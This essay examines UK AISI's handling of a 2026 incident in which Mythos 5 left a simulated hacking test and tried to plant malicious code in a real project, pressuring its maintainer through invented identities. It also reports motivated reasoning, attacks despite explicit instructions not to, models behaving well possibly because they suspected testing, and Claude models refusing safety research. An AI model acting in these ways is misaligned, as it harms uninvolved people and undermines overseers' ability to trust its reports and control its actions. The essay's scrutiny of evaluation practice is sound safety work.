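In July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic and found that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the simulation. The model had tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

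UK AISI told the public a week later. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The gap is probably real but less certain than it looks, because most of the actions came from one long episode, and some later runs picked up accounts and instructions left behind by an earlier run.

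UK AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the models to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the test. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve without going out of bounds. A critic could see these admissions as excuses for Mythos 5, but they also embarrassed UK AISI, which would have looked better if it had blamed the model for everything.

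Anthropic's first response drew attention to the testing, saying the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating AI agents safely, according to a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also criticised the institute. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he agreed with Martin about the monitoring.

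On 23 October the institute published a much longer investigation of the model itself, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

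With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The researchers also found that Mythos 5 often claimed the maintainer was part of the simulation, for reasons that did not support the claim. For example, it cited a file meant for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They called this a form of "motivated reasoning" and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in any other model they compared.

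They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Share of simulated runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
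| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The best evidence against deference is how the researchers interpreted the low scores. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and a lenient tester could have announced that the company had fixed the problem, a conclusion Anthropic would surely have preferred. Järviniemi and colleagues did not, because they found that the newer models were much more likely to suspect they were being tested and might have behaved well only for that reason.

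The investigation still depended on Anthropic in several ways. The two organisations shared and discussed their findings as they worked, and agreed on who could read the full transcripts. The researchers couldn't explain the model's behaviour with much confidence because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained it. They also used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulated scenarios. An institute on bad terms with Anthropic could probably have done much less of this work.

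The institute also risked little by being critical by October, because Anthropic accepted the basic facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged "concerning behavior" and said the model's unsanctioned actions had affected real people and organisations. A finding that the company disputed would be a harder test of the institute's willingness to criticise it. UK AISI has asked METR for an independent review and is giving it the transcripts, so the review may show whether the institute left out anything important.

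### How UK AISI treated OpenAI

The closest thing to favouritism towards Anthropic is in the institute's headlines. In September, between its two reports on Anthropic's Mythos 5, it published one on an OpenAI model, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Neither of the headlines on Mythos 5, in August and October, named the model. The October blog post was UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Yet Mythos 5 had attacked real people, and in the simulations it attempted attacks nearly twice as often as Astra. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned that OpenAI's model was dangerous, but not that Anthropic's model was involved in the institute's incident.

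There are fair explanations for this. The August incident involved models from two companies and mistakes by the institute, while the September report was about a single model that UK AISI had tested before its release. The October subheading and the full paper's title do name Mythos 5. Still, "Mythos 5 attacked real people during our test" would have been just as accurate, and the institute had written that kind of headline in September.

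The reports themselves do not show this difference. The October investigation contains more damaging detail about Mythos 5 than about any other model. Järviniemi and colleagues also treated Astra's bad result more cautiously than Mythos 5's. Astra stated in 89% of its simulated runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so the researchers warned that it might behave differently on the real internet. They left Astra out of their recreation of the July incident for a similar reason. Both decisions were sensible and happened to help OpenAI.

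UK AISI had found less to criticise in its earlier work on Claude. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside a lab. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but reported that two Claude models often refused to help with the research, an awkward result for a company founded to make AI safe. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary of this line of work, UK AISI discussed three Anthropic models, one of them an unreleased version. Anthropic's cooperation seems to have brought it more scrutiny here, since testers can only find faults in models they can examine.

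Three reports within three months are far too few to measure a moderate bias, and the models had done different things. The reports do make it hard to argue that UK AISI generally protects Anthropic, but they can't show whether the institute was slower to investigate the company or dropped a criticism after talking to its staff. The institute could make this easier to check by publishing a list of the changes each lab requested before a report's release and marking the ones it accepted.
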